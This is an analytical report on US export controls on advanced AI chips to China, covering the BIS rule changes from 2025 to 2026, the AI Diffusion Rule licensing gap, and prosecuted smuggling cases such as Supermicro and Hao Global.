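### The H20 licence requirement and its reversal

BIS's handling of the H20 shows how much policy can change without a new rule. President Trump overturned the refusal to license the chip after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against it. By August BIS had approved sales on condition that the US government received 15% of the proceeds. AMD received similar terms for its MI308 chip.

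The payment may not be legal. The Constitution forbids the federal government from taxing exports, and the statute that authorizes the controls forbids BIS from charging a fee to consider or issue a licence. The Congressional Research Service raises both problems but doesn't resolve them.

The April 2025 restriction was the kind of quick update that supporters of frequent revision ask for, but it did not last because the president preferred to allow the sales. Neither the restriction nor its reversal appeared in the Federal Register, so a count of published rules would omit both.

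### The Affiliates Rule

BIS's Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, was meant to stop listed companies from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. It applied to foreign companies at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed ones. It also covered affiliates of companies on BIS's list of military end users and of some people under financial sanctions.

The rule added together the stakes held by listed companies, so a distributor owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another faced the restrictions even though neither company controlled it. The Treasury Department already used the same test for financial sanctions.

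A company can avoid a 50% test by reducing its stake to 49%. The test also misses front companies that belong on paper to a private individual with no ties to a listed entity. But it would have spared BIS from finding and naming every new subsidiary of a company like Huawei.

In October 2025, less than two weeks after the rule took effect, China announced broad new export controls on rare earths and other materials for advanced manufacturing, including its own 50% ownership rule. Exports of rare-earth magnets to the United States, Japan, South Korea and Europe slowed sharply, and in some cases effectively stopped. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea. On 1 November, the White House announced that each side would suspend its new controls for a year, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The American suspension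 took effect on 10 November.

The second suspension followed the same pattern. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the date from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. On 9 November China also announced a two-month extension of its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) attributes China's extension to the eighth round of trade talks. The Congressional Research Service dates the American extension to September, the month of Xi's visit to Washington, so the two governments may have agreed to it well before the bureau issued the notice.

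### The January 2026 rule on H200 sales

The next change allowed much more powerful chips into China. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if it paid the government 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so its TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20. Its memory is also faster than the H100's.

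The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, put the decision into effect. The chips still need a licence, but reviewers now consider qualifying applications case by case instead of presuming denial. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The TPP limit is more than four times the level at which the strictest controls begin.

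The administration appears to have set the limits to fit products it already wanted to allow. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 based on AMD's published speeds, just under the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 is well above it.

Besides capping the volume at half of US shipments, the rule requires a chip to have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The application must list remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, or owned by companies there. An American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must test the chips, though it can test a sample from each batch.

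Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Reviewers still presume denial of applications to ship the same chip to China directly from Taiwan, or to supply a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. Tencent would therefore have a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shenzhen than in Johor, Malaysia.

Routing the chips through the United States also let the government collect its 25%. A separate presidential proclamation in January placed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, except those intended for American use. Chips going from Taiwan to China incur the tariff when they enter the United States for testing.

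BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year. By May 2026 it had reportedly approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Beijing set up its own approval process for imports, and in November an estimated 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese permission. China's response limited how much computing power its companies gained from the much looser American policy.

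### Why did new restrictions slow down?

Trade talks are the best-supported explanation for the period after October 2025. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration had withheld some export-control actions since that autumn to secure a trade deal and make progress before meetings between the two presidents. The timing fits well, since additions under China stopped in October 2025 and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule the following month. But trade talks explain less about earlier in the year, when BIS was still listing Chinese companies and restricting chips despite the tariff dispute.

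Miller & Chevalier mention staff turnover and the government shutdown of autumn 2025, mainly to explain why BIS processed licences more slowly and dealt less with the public. Neither seems enough to explain a gap of 22 months. The shutdown lasted about six weeks, from 1 October to 12 November, and during it BIS added 29 entries to the Entity List and suspended the Affiliates Rule.

BIS also issued rules on other subjects. It eased controls on exports to Syria and on civilian firearms in September 2025, eased controls on some civil drones in January 2026, and gave the United Arab Emirates more favourable treatment in July 2026. The staff shortage therefore didn't prevent BIS from publishing rules that the administration wanted, though losing experienced staff could still have made a complicated chip rule harder to write, since few people know the subject well.

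Another explanation is that officials preferred enforcing existing rules to writing new ones. BIS received $44 million more for enforcement in the 2026 financial year, and it has asked for a further $215 million for 2027, which would more than double the enforcement team. *Mind the Gap*, a CSIS analysis (Powers 2026), also finds Commerce emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. The change of emphasis seems real, but enforcement could not replace the missing rules. Investigators can penalise a company for breaking a licence requirement, but they can do much less when a Chinese company rents chips that no rule prevents it from renting.

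The administration has mostly defended its individual decisions and said less about how often it revises the rules. In May 2025, BIS said the AI Diffusion Rule stifled innovation and burdened companies, and it promised a replacement. The AI Action Plan, published that July, called for exporting American AI technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". In January 2026, BIS said H200 sales would neither reduce American capacity nor help China make advanced chips. These statements suggest that the administration saw wider sales of American chips as an advantage and broad licensing as a burden, so it could consider a long period without new restrictions a success.

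BIS's account of the November 2026 rule is harder to reconcile with this. The rule calls the new control on data centres "a logical extension of existing controls", which raises the question of why it took so long. According to BIS's press release, the National Security Council (the president's security staff) and the Treasury ordered the rule and wrote it. Agencies do not usually credit other departments with their own regulations, and the Congressional Research Service infers that the two had pressured BIS to issue it. The Washington Examiner editorial *Congress must hold Lutnick to the new China chip rule* (2026) goes further, asserting that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted the controls.

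The timing also suggests outside pressure. BIS's regulatory plan had called for formally repealing the AI Diffusion Rule by the end of September 2026, but the rule came out seven weeks later, after press reports about Nvidia and Megaspeed. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to that scandal. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) but said that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

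### Neglect or deliberate choice?

Over the 22 months, BIS was more active before it suspended the Affiliates Rule on 10 November 2025 than afterwards. In the first 299 days it restricted the H20, listed Chinese companies in March, September and October, and wrote the Affiliates Rule, though it failed to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. In the remaining 374 days it published no new restrictions on chips and added no entities under China. It did reportedly refuse Nvidia a licence for another chip, the B30, and in May 2026 it reminded exporters of a 2023 rule.

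The evidence of deliberate choice is much stronger in the second period, even though that period looks more like neglect. The administration gave up the Affiliates Rule, which was already in force, in exchange for a Chinese concession. A defender of the trade could reasonably say that American factories needed the rare-earth magnets more than BIS needed the rule. The H200 decision was equally deliberate, and its conditions even specified who could own the testing laboratory.

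The case for neglect is stronger where officials knew about a problem and made no visible decision. BIS asked about cloud rentals in 2023 but did not restrict them until 2026. In May 2025 it concluded that Huawei had probably developed its Ascend AI chips in violation of the controls, but it did not list the factories that made the chips, even though industry experts had reportedly already identified them. Megaspeed stayed off the list for 17 months after American agents visited its premises. Some media reports claim that senior Commerce officials ignored intelligence warnings about the company, which would make that delay a choice as well.

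A required annual review might have forced a decision in these cases, or at least an explanation. It would have made little difference for the H20, the H200 or the Affiliates Rule, because officials had already considered those questions and the president chose to allow the sales or make the trade.

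## What happened while the AI Diffusion Rule was neither enforced nor repealed?

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the AI Diffusion Rule, the broadest American rule on AI chips, but formally did so only in November 2026. For those 18 months the rule remained law, while the officials responsible for it had orders not to enforce it. This episode is the closest test of the atrophy argument, because BIS left a major rule unrepaired while data centres in Southeast Asia were buying more and more chips. It also led to a still unresolved dispute about whether Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia or Singapore.

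### What the rule would have required

The Biden administration published the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. One of its aims was to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through foreign firms that did not need a licence, a gap that CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes. BIS's answer was to require a licence for the whole world and then exempt the countries it trusted. The Congressional Research Service describes three tiers:

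| Tier | Countries | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| I | The United States and 18 partners | No licence needed |
| II | Most others, including Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand | Licence needed, with limits on total computing power |
| III | China, Russia, North Korea and others under arms embargoes | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |

The limit for a typical Tier II country was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A company could buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year under an exception for small orders, and these chips did not count towards the limit.

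A data centre operator could also apply to become a "validated end user". Once BIS had vetted the operator, exporters could supply it without a licence for each shipment. These authorisations had their own limits, meant to stop China or anyone else from building up computing power through intermediaries.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Malaysian-owned operator ordering ten thousand H100s would have needed a licence or an authorisation for the first time, and its purchases would have counted against a fixed allowance. The rule would have changed much less for a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, which already needed a licence.

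The rule formally took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Several governments objected to being in Tier II, and some American companies lobbied against the rule.

### How an older requirement got caught up in the new one

Once everyone outside the exempt countries needed a licence, BIS had less need for its separate 2023 provision on Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. It therefore moved the requirement for the most powerful chips from section 744.23 of the EAR, which covers particular users and uses, to section 742.6, where it became part of the worldwide requirement. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes this as converting a control on users into a control on destinations. The requirement for the less powerful chips in entry 3A090.b stayed in section 744.23.

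On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS issued a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Jeffery Kessler, the head of the bureau, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS argued that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS promised a formal repeal and a replacement, but the press release did not mention the older requirements that the rule had absorbed.

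An exporter who took the announcement literally could conclude that a sale of Nvidia's best chips to Tencent's Malaysian subsidiary did not need a licence, because the only provision that required one was in a rule that BIS had promised not to enforce. The same sale of weaker 3A090.b chips would still have needed a licence, because BIS had never moved that requirement. Probably nobody intended to control the weaker chips more strictly than the best ones.

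A bigger problem with the literal reading is that it would have allowed sales of those chips to Shanghai, because the worldwide provision had absorbed the licence requirement for shipments to China itself. Hardly anyone seems to have believed such sales were allowed. Bloomberg's Hawkins reports in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* that exporters widely understood that BIS would keep enforcing the controls that had applied to 45 countries since 2023. But BIS did not tell them whether sales to any customers in the rest of the world still needed a licence.

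### A year without a clear answer

Within weeks, companies were unsure which rules to follow. At a BIS advisory committee meeting in June 2025, Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association reported that some members did not know whether the 2022 and 2023 chip rules still applied. Others had heard that they could still use licence exceptions created by the rule BIS was planning to repeal. Felice Laird, a consultant and former Commerce official, said she would advise clients to follow the published rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is 'Incredibly Unclear,' Industry Officials Say*. She doubted that a company could safely rely on "something on the website" to excuse it from regulations in the Federal Register.

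The administration twice drafted a replacement rule that would have settled the matter. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). According to the Congressional Research Service, Reuters had seen a February draft that would have considered foreign investment in American data centres, or security guarantees, as a condition for licensing exports of 200,000 chips or more. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had reportedly accepted similar terms in November 2025, so BIS was already applying part of the policy without a general rule.

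Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, whether BIS could suspend a rule in this way. Commerce replied that it was only using its enforcement discretion, and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department finished repealing it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), dated 12 May, rejected the discretion argument and concluded that a blanket refusal to enforce a rule is itself a rule, which BIS must submit to Congress before it can take effect. BIS had not done so, so the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in force.

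The decision changed little in practice because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) says it added to the confusion. The decision also supported Laird's caution, since companies that had stopped following the rule were relying on a promise from BIS rather than a change in the law.

### The guidance of 31 May 2026

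On Friday 29 May, an anonymous paper called "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. It argued that Chinese companies could now buy the most advanced AI chips in most countries without a licence. It also claimed, without giving evidence, that BIS had confirmed this in writing to one company that spring. A BIS official told Hawkins that the claim about written confirmation was false. When asked whether BIS had confirmed the gap in any other written communication, the official said BIS was reviewing its records.

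BIS published its guidance that Sunday, confirming that the 2023 requirement still applied. The promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule covered only sales to other customers. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) stated that the guidance also applied to servers containing the chips.

BIS also allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres, a term it did not define, to keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice". The EAR normally forbid people to use or service an item they know was exported illegally, and Baker McKenzie interprets the guidance as relief from that prohibition.

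### Did the gap exist?

The official from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) who spoke to Hawkins said that anyone who had sold the chips to Chinese companies abroad without a licence had broken the law, even before the guidance. The best evidence for this is the H200 rule of January 2026, in which BIS said it was maintaining a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. That would make little sense if those companies did not need a licence. Outside experts read the rule that way at the time. *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, listed the restriction on Chinese-owned data centres abroad among the rule's main features. Some companies also kept applying for licences, including to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia.

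However, Hawkins reports that some Trump officials and export-control specialists privately believed no licence had been needed until the guidance came out. The wording of the May 2025 announcement supports their view, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and made no exceptions. A year later, BIS described this more narrowly, as a decision not to enforce the rule's "new compliance requirements". The exemption for existing data centres is also hard to reconcile with BIS's position, because if every unlicensed sale had been illegal, BIS was letting buyers keep using illegally exported chips.

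BIS probably never meant to exempt these sales, but a reasonable exporter could have read its press release as doing so. A company accused of selling to a Chinese subsidiary in March 2026, for example, could cite the release in its defense, along with officials who had read it the same way.

Nvidia's position was different because BIS had sent it a letter requiring a licence for sales to Chinese customers anywhere in the world, and AMD was under similar restrictions. The supposed gap applied to the companies that build Nvidia's and AMD's chips into servers, and most of the chips reach customers through these companies. An Nvidia spokesperson said these partners had always behaved as though there was no gap, and dismissed the loophole as a "social media story".

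Saif Khan, who worked on the chip rules in the Biden administration, made a related argument that BIS had accidentally disabled the rule requiring chip foundries to check their customers. Presuming that an unfamiliar designer's chip is controlled achieves little if the foundry can send that customer a controlled chip without a licence, and the AI Diffusion Rule was what required a licence in most countries. BIS denied this too. The May guidance did not address the question, and even if it restored the licence requirement for openly Chinese designers, it would not obviously have covered a front company whose owners on paper were Singaporean.

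### How many chips did Chinese companies buy?

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many chips exporters shipped. Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters quoted one unnamed person in the chip industry, with "deep supply-chain knowledge", who estimated hundreds of thousands. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) gives the same figure and credits it to a source of the South China Morning Post. The source is apparently the same person, so the two articles should not count as independent evidence. Five days after the Reuters article, Hawkins wrote that it was unclear whether any such sales had happened.

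If the estimate were true, even its low end would exceed the computing power of a year's supply of Chinese chips. "Hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000, and 200,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips have about as much arithmetic performance as 450,000 H100s. CFR estimated in January 2026 that a million H200s would add 250% to the computing power China could install that year using only its own chips. This implies that a year of Chinese chips was worth about 400,000 H200s, or the same number of H100s, since the two have the same arithmetic performance.

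Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote that Chinese companies had been buying the chips, "very likely at scale", but the Reuters report gives no data from him. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) says the number is unclear but calls the breach "likely significant". It cites a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese companies have subsidiaries. Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could explain a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia.

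The orders and shipments do not show who bought the chips. American cloud companies and local operators were also building data centres in the region, and some of the local operators rented computing power to Chinese customers. Renting did not generally require a licence at the time, so a Chinese company that wanted Blackwell chips could rent them more easily than it could buy them through a disputed gap. FDD also treats BIS's exemption for existing data centres as a sign that companies had made illegal sales. It may be one, but BIS could equally have included the exemption because it did not know what had been sold and wanted to avoid shutting down working data centres.

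The denials are not strong evidence either. BIS was defending its own conduct, and Nvidia has an interest in playing down the sales. The licence applications for Alibaba show that some sellers were careful, but sellers that thought they did not need a licence would not have applied. Server makers' records of sales to Chinese-owned companies between 13 May 2025 and 31 May 2026 would be much better evidence. Hawkins reported in June that officials were looking into whether companies had taken advantage of the gap. Until results are available, it is reasonable to think some sales took place, but the figure of hundreds of thousands is little more than a rumour.

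### Inaction, bad drafting or policy?

The largest change was a policy choice, not an oversight by BIS. The Trump administration openly opposed requiring licences for Malaysian, Thai or Singaporean companies. If chips reached China through such companies after May 2025, that decision was part of the reason.

The uncertainty about Chinese-owned companies came mainly from poor drafting by both administrations. Biden's officials merged a narrow, widely accepted requirement into a broad, unpopular one and didn't say what would happen if their successors dropped the broad one. Trump's officials then suspended the whole rule without checking what else it contained, or at least without telling exporters, although one more sentence in the press release would have prevented the confusion.

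BIS's inaction prolonged the confusion. Companies raised it publicly in June 2025, but BIS did not publish its answer, a document of about a page, until 383 days after the press release. The episode supports the case for BIS maintaining its rules more actively. It gives much less support to the narrower claim that controls weaken because products and companies change while the text stays the same. The requirement became unclear on the day of the announcement, before buyers had time to adapt, and it was vulnerable only because BIS had rewritten it four months earlier.

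More frequent revisions would not necessarily have corrected the mistake. In January 2026 BIS amended the two relevant sections of the regulations, 742.6 and 744.23, to set the terms for H200 sales, but it left the disputed requirement in place.

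## How do chips reach China through front companies and freight forwarders?

Shipping Nvidia's best chips to China has required a licence since October 2022, and prosecutors allege that smugglers evaded this rule by lying about who the customer was. The rule is older and clearer than the one for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In 2025 some exporters could argue that they didn't need a licence to sell the chips to a subsidiary in Malaysia, but hardly anyone argued this about shipments to China itself. Most of the public evidence of smuggling comes from indictments and press releases, which give only the prosecution's account, and few of the accused are known to have pleaded guilty.

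### The route in court records

A diversion starts with a buyer who can get the chips without a licence. In the largest American case, the alleged buyer was a company in Southeast Asia that ordered directly from the server maker. In most of the other American cases, the buyer was a small company in the United States. A sale from one American company to another is not normally an export, so the seller doesn't need to apply for a licence or make an export filing.

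The buyer then lies about who will use the chips. It may claim to be the user itself, or name a customer in a country where exporters can send them freely. Sellers rely heavily on these statements because they often know little about what happens after delivery.

Next, the chips go to a warehouse or a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for other businesses. Using a forwarder is normal, and the forwarder may not know what is in the boxes. But it is hard to tell from a forwarder's address on a delivery form where the goods will end up. In several cases, people allegedly repackaged or relabelled the chips at this stage.

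Someone then ships the chips on to mainland China or Hong Kong. If this second shipment starts in Malaysia, American customs officers never see it, and the papers for the first shipment may have looked fine. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which the paperwork named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and appeared valid when the goods left the United States. According to prosecutors, neither destination required a licence at the time.

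Chinese law does not prohibit trading in the chips, so buyers can use or resell them openly once they arrive. Violating US export controls is not a crime in China either, so Chinese police have little reason to investigate. American prosecutors can charge people in China but usually cannot arrest them, so in practice the United States has to stop the chips before they reach China or punish the people it can reach elsewhere.

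### The Supermicro case

Supermicro, a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who ran its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Prosecutors say Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan before they went to Company-1. A logistics company then allegedly repackaged them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The servers contained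 H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the indictment.

The $2.5 billion figure often cited in news reports on this case is the value of all the servers Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, was diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that "massive quantities" went to China over the whole period, but they did not quantify the rest in their March announcement, so the true figure could be much higher than $510 million.

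The alleged diversions averaged about $170 million a week in those three weeks, compared with about $24 million a week for Company-1's purchases over the two years. Prosecutors say the defendants had become more brazen. Buyers may also have hurried because exporters expected the AI Diffusion Rule to require a licence for most of Southeast Asia from 15 May, though this is only an inference from the dates.

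As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, put holds on shipments and began audits, but Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds removed. Prosecutors say Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, but prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China.

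The conspirators allegedly planned to deceive the US government in the same way. On 18 December 2025, the day before a Commerce Department inspection, a camera recorded Sun and others moving serial-number stickers between boxes and replicas. According to EconoTimes, Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels would have trouble detecting this deception.

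Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and the court has scheduled his sentencing for September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April and is awaiting trial (Bloomberg, 2026, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*). Chang remains a fugitive.

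On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a fourth person, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who is also a fugitive. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that he used his companies to hide orders for customers in China and for Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre business that BIS had put on the Entity List in November. One of his companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to prosecutors quoted in The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). If prosecutors prove this, the case will have an unusually direct link to the military use the controls are meant to prevent.

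Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, as the company notes in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Its chief executive says the defendants deceived the company too. That fits the allegations about the audits, but one of the defendants sat on the company's board.

### Small companies in the United States

The other American cases mostly involve obscure companies that bought chips in the United States and exported them. The best established case is that of Hao Global, a Texas company. It and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the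 shipping papers, and the chips went to mainland China, Hong Kong and other places.

US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei told reporters that Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources" (KEDT, 2025). More than $50 million in transfers from China helped pay for the chips. Agents arrested Hsu in May 2025, but prosecutors did not announce the case until 8 December. On the same day, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of the two chips Hsu had smuggled, to approved Chinese customers. This did not affect the case against Hsu, because those sales would require a licence and he had never had one.

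Prosecutors also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, in the wider investigation. They allege that Gong's workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN", at warehouses in the United States, and that the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, allegedly helped organise inspectors and discussed a false story to get detained equipment released. Both men were in custody in December 2025, awaiting further proceedings.

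The much smaller Florida case involves Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a property deal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) names four defendants, who allegedly conspired from September 2023 to November 2025 to send chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They completed two exports, totalling 400 A100s, between October 2024 and January 2025. By TPP, that is equivalent to about 126 H100s. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

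One of the four, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied the chips through his Alabama company. Prosecutors describe the company as a licensed distributor of Nvidia processors (Fortune, 2025), so the alleged smugglers did not have to deceive their supplier. The Justice Department announced the charges in November 2025 and was seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s.

ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, was founded soon after the first chip rule came out in October 2022. In August 2025, the Justice Department announced charges against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, alleging that they had used the company to send chips, including H100s, to China until July of that year. The department identified a shipment from December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones as violations. Part of the evidence in the complaint was that the goods went to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, but other companies,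 in Hong Kong and mainland China, paid for them.

Prosecutors took much longer to charge Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, another company in the Los Angeles area. They obtained an indictment on 29 September 2026, and agents arrested him two days later. The alleged smuggling of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore took place in 2023 and 2024, according to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) does not name the maker of the servers.

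In one order, Lui allegedly bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million and shipped them to Kuala Lumpur. Another alleged member of the scheme later admitted to an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. At that price, about $280,000 each, $300 million would buy roughly 1,070 servers. Lui faces charges of smuggling and of conspiring to violate export controls and launder money.

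In another case, US prosecutors indicted three people in late March 2026 over an alleged attempt to send servers to China. Their evidence includes a purchase order dated 29 December 2023, more than two years before the indictment, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. CRN matched the model number to a Supermicro server. Prosecutors did not accuse Supermicro of wrongdoing in that case either.

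### Did prosecutors in Taiwan charge Nvidia employees?

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, indicted a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, surnamed Chang. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) also names two sales managers at Supermicro's Taiwan branch and the chief executive of Albatron Technology, a Supermicro distributor. The Nvidia manager is not the Steven Chang in the New York case, who worked for Supermicro.

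Reports differ on whether there were eight or nine defendants. Prosecutors charged eight people with breach of trust and forging documents, and a ninth in a related case about money allegedly siphoned from a distributor (Taipei Times, 2026). They want a five-year sentence for the Nvidia manager, whom they consider the central figure (The Next Web, *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China*, 2026).

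The case concerns 130 servers containing B300s, a newer chip than any in the American cases above. The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026) reports that 74 allegedly reached China, some through Indonesia and Japan, and that officials seized the other 56 at Taiwan's border. The case became public in May, when prosecutors detained three people over shipments to Hong Kong. According to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*, they alleged that export declarations had misdescribed the goods and named a country in Northeast Asia as the destination. At the price prosecutors gave then, about $312,500 a server, the 74 servers would be worth about $23 million.

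Singapore's case started earlier but has produced less evidence about China. In February 2025, prosecutors there charged two Singaporeans and a Chinese citizen with fraud, accusing them of lying to server suppliers in 2023 and 2024 about the end users. The transactions were worth about $390 million. K. Shanmugam, then the law minister, said an anonymous tip had led to the investigation. The servers, supplied by Dell and Supermicro, had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and probably contained Nvidia chips. Shanmugam did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. The court repeatedly adjourned the case during 2025.

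In both Taiwan and Singapore, the main charges concern dishonesty rather than exporting chips without an American licence. Taiwanese prosecutors can allege that managers betrayed their employers and forged papers, and Singaporean prosecutors can allege that buyers defrauded suppliers. This lets them act without enforcing American law, but a buyer who was honest about sending servers to China might not have committed these offences.

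### Which countries recur?

| Case | Places between seller and final buyer | Alleged or admitted conduct | First arrest or charge | Months from start to charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Taiwan; unnamed Southeast Asian country | 2024 to December 2025 | March 2026 | 15–26 |
| Hao Global | Hong Kong and others | October 2024 to May 2025 | May 2025 | 7 |
| Florida | Malaysia, Thailand | September 2023 to November 2025 | November 2025 | 26 |
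| ALX Solutions | Singapore, Malaysia | October 2022 to July 2025 | August 2025 | 34 |
| EarthMade | Malaysia, Singapore | 2023 to 2024 | September 2026 | 33–44 |
| Keelung | Indonesia, Japan, Hong Kong | Probably late 2025 to 2026 | May 2026 | Probably under 12 |
| Singapore | Singapore, Malaysia | 2023 to 2024 | February 2025 | 14–25 |

Some delays are ranges because prosecutors have given only the year the conduct began. The Keelung dates are estimated from when B300 servers went on sale.

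Malaysia appears in four of the seven cases and Singapore in three. This could partly reflect where investigators search, since they may already suspect those countries and check shipments through them more closely. But both countries also have a large legitimate electronics trade, which makes diverted shipments harder to spot.

The licence requirement of November 2026 covers every Southeast Asian country named in the table, but not Taiwan or Japan. The Keelung defendants allegedly moved servers through Japan before the requirement came into force.

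### Which safeguards failed?

The buyer's statement about the end user failed as a safeguard in nearly every case, as expected when the buyer is lying. It is more useful to ask why nobody caught the lie.

Supermicro's compliance staff noticed that Company-1's purchases were growing suspiciously and stopped some shipments, but a board member and a regional manager allegedly got the shipments moving again. More screening staff would not have helped much if executives could overrule them. The audits might still have worked if the auditors had chosen which servers to switch on and test.

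In the Florida case, the supplier allegedly knew where the chips were going, so its duty to check the customer offered no protection against diversion. The Keelung case has a similar problem. Nvidia required staff to visit any client ordering more than eight high-end servers, according to the prosecutors' document described by PBS. An order for 130 would have required a visit, but prosecutors say people inside Nvidia and Supermicro were part of the scheme.

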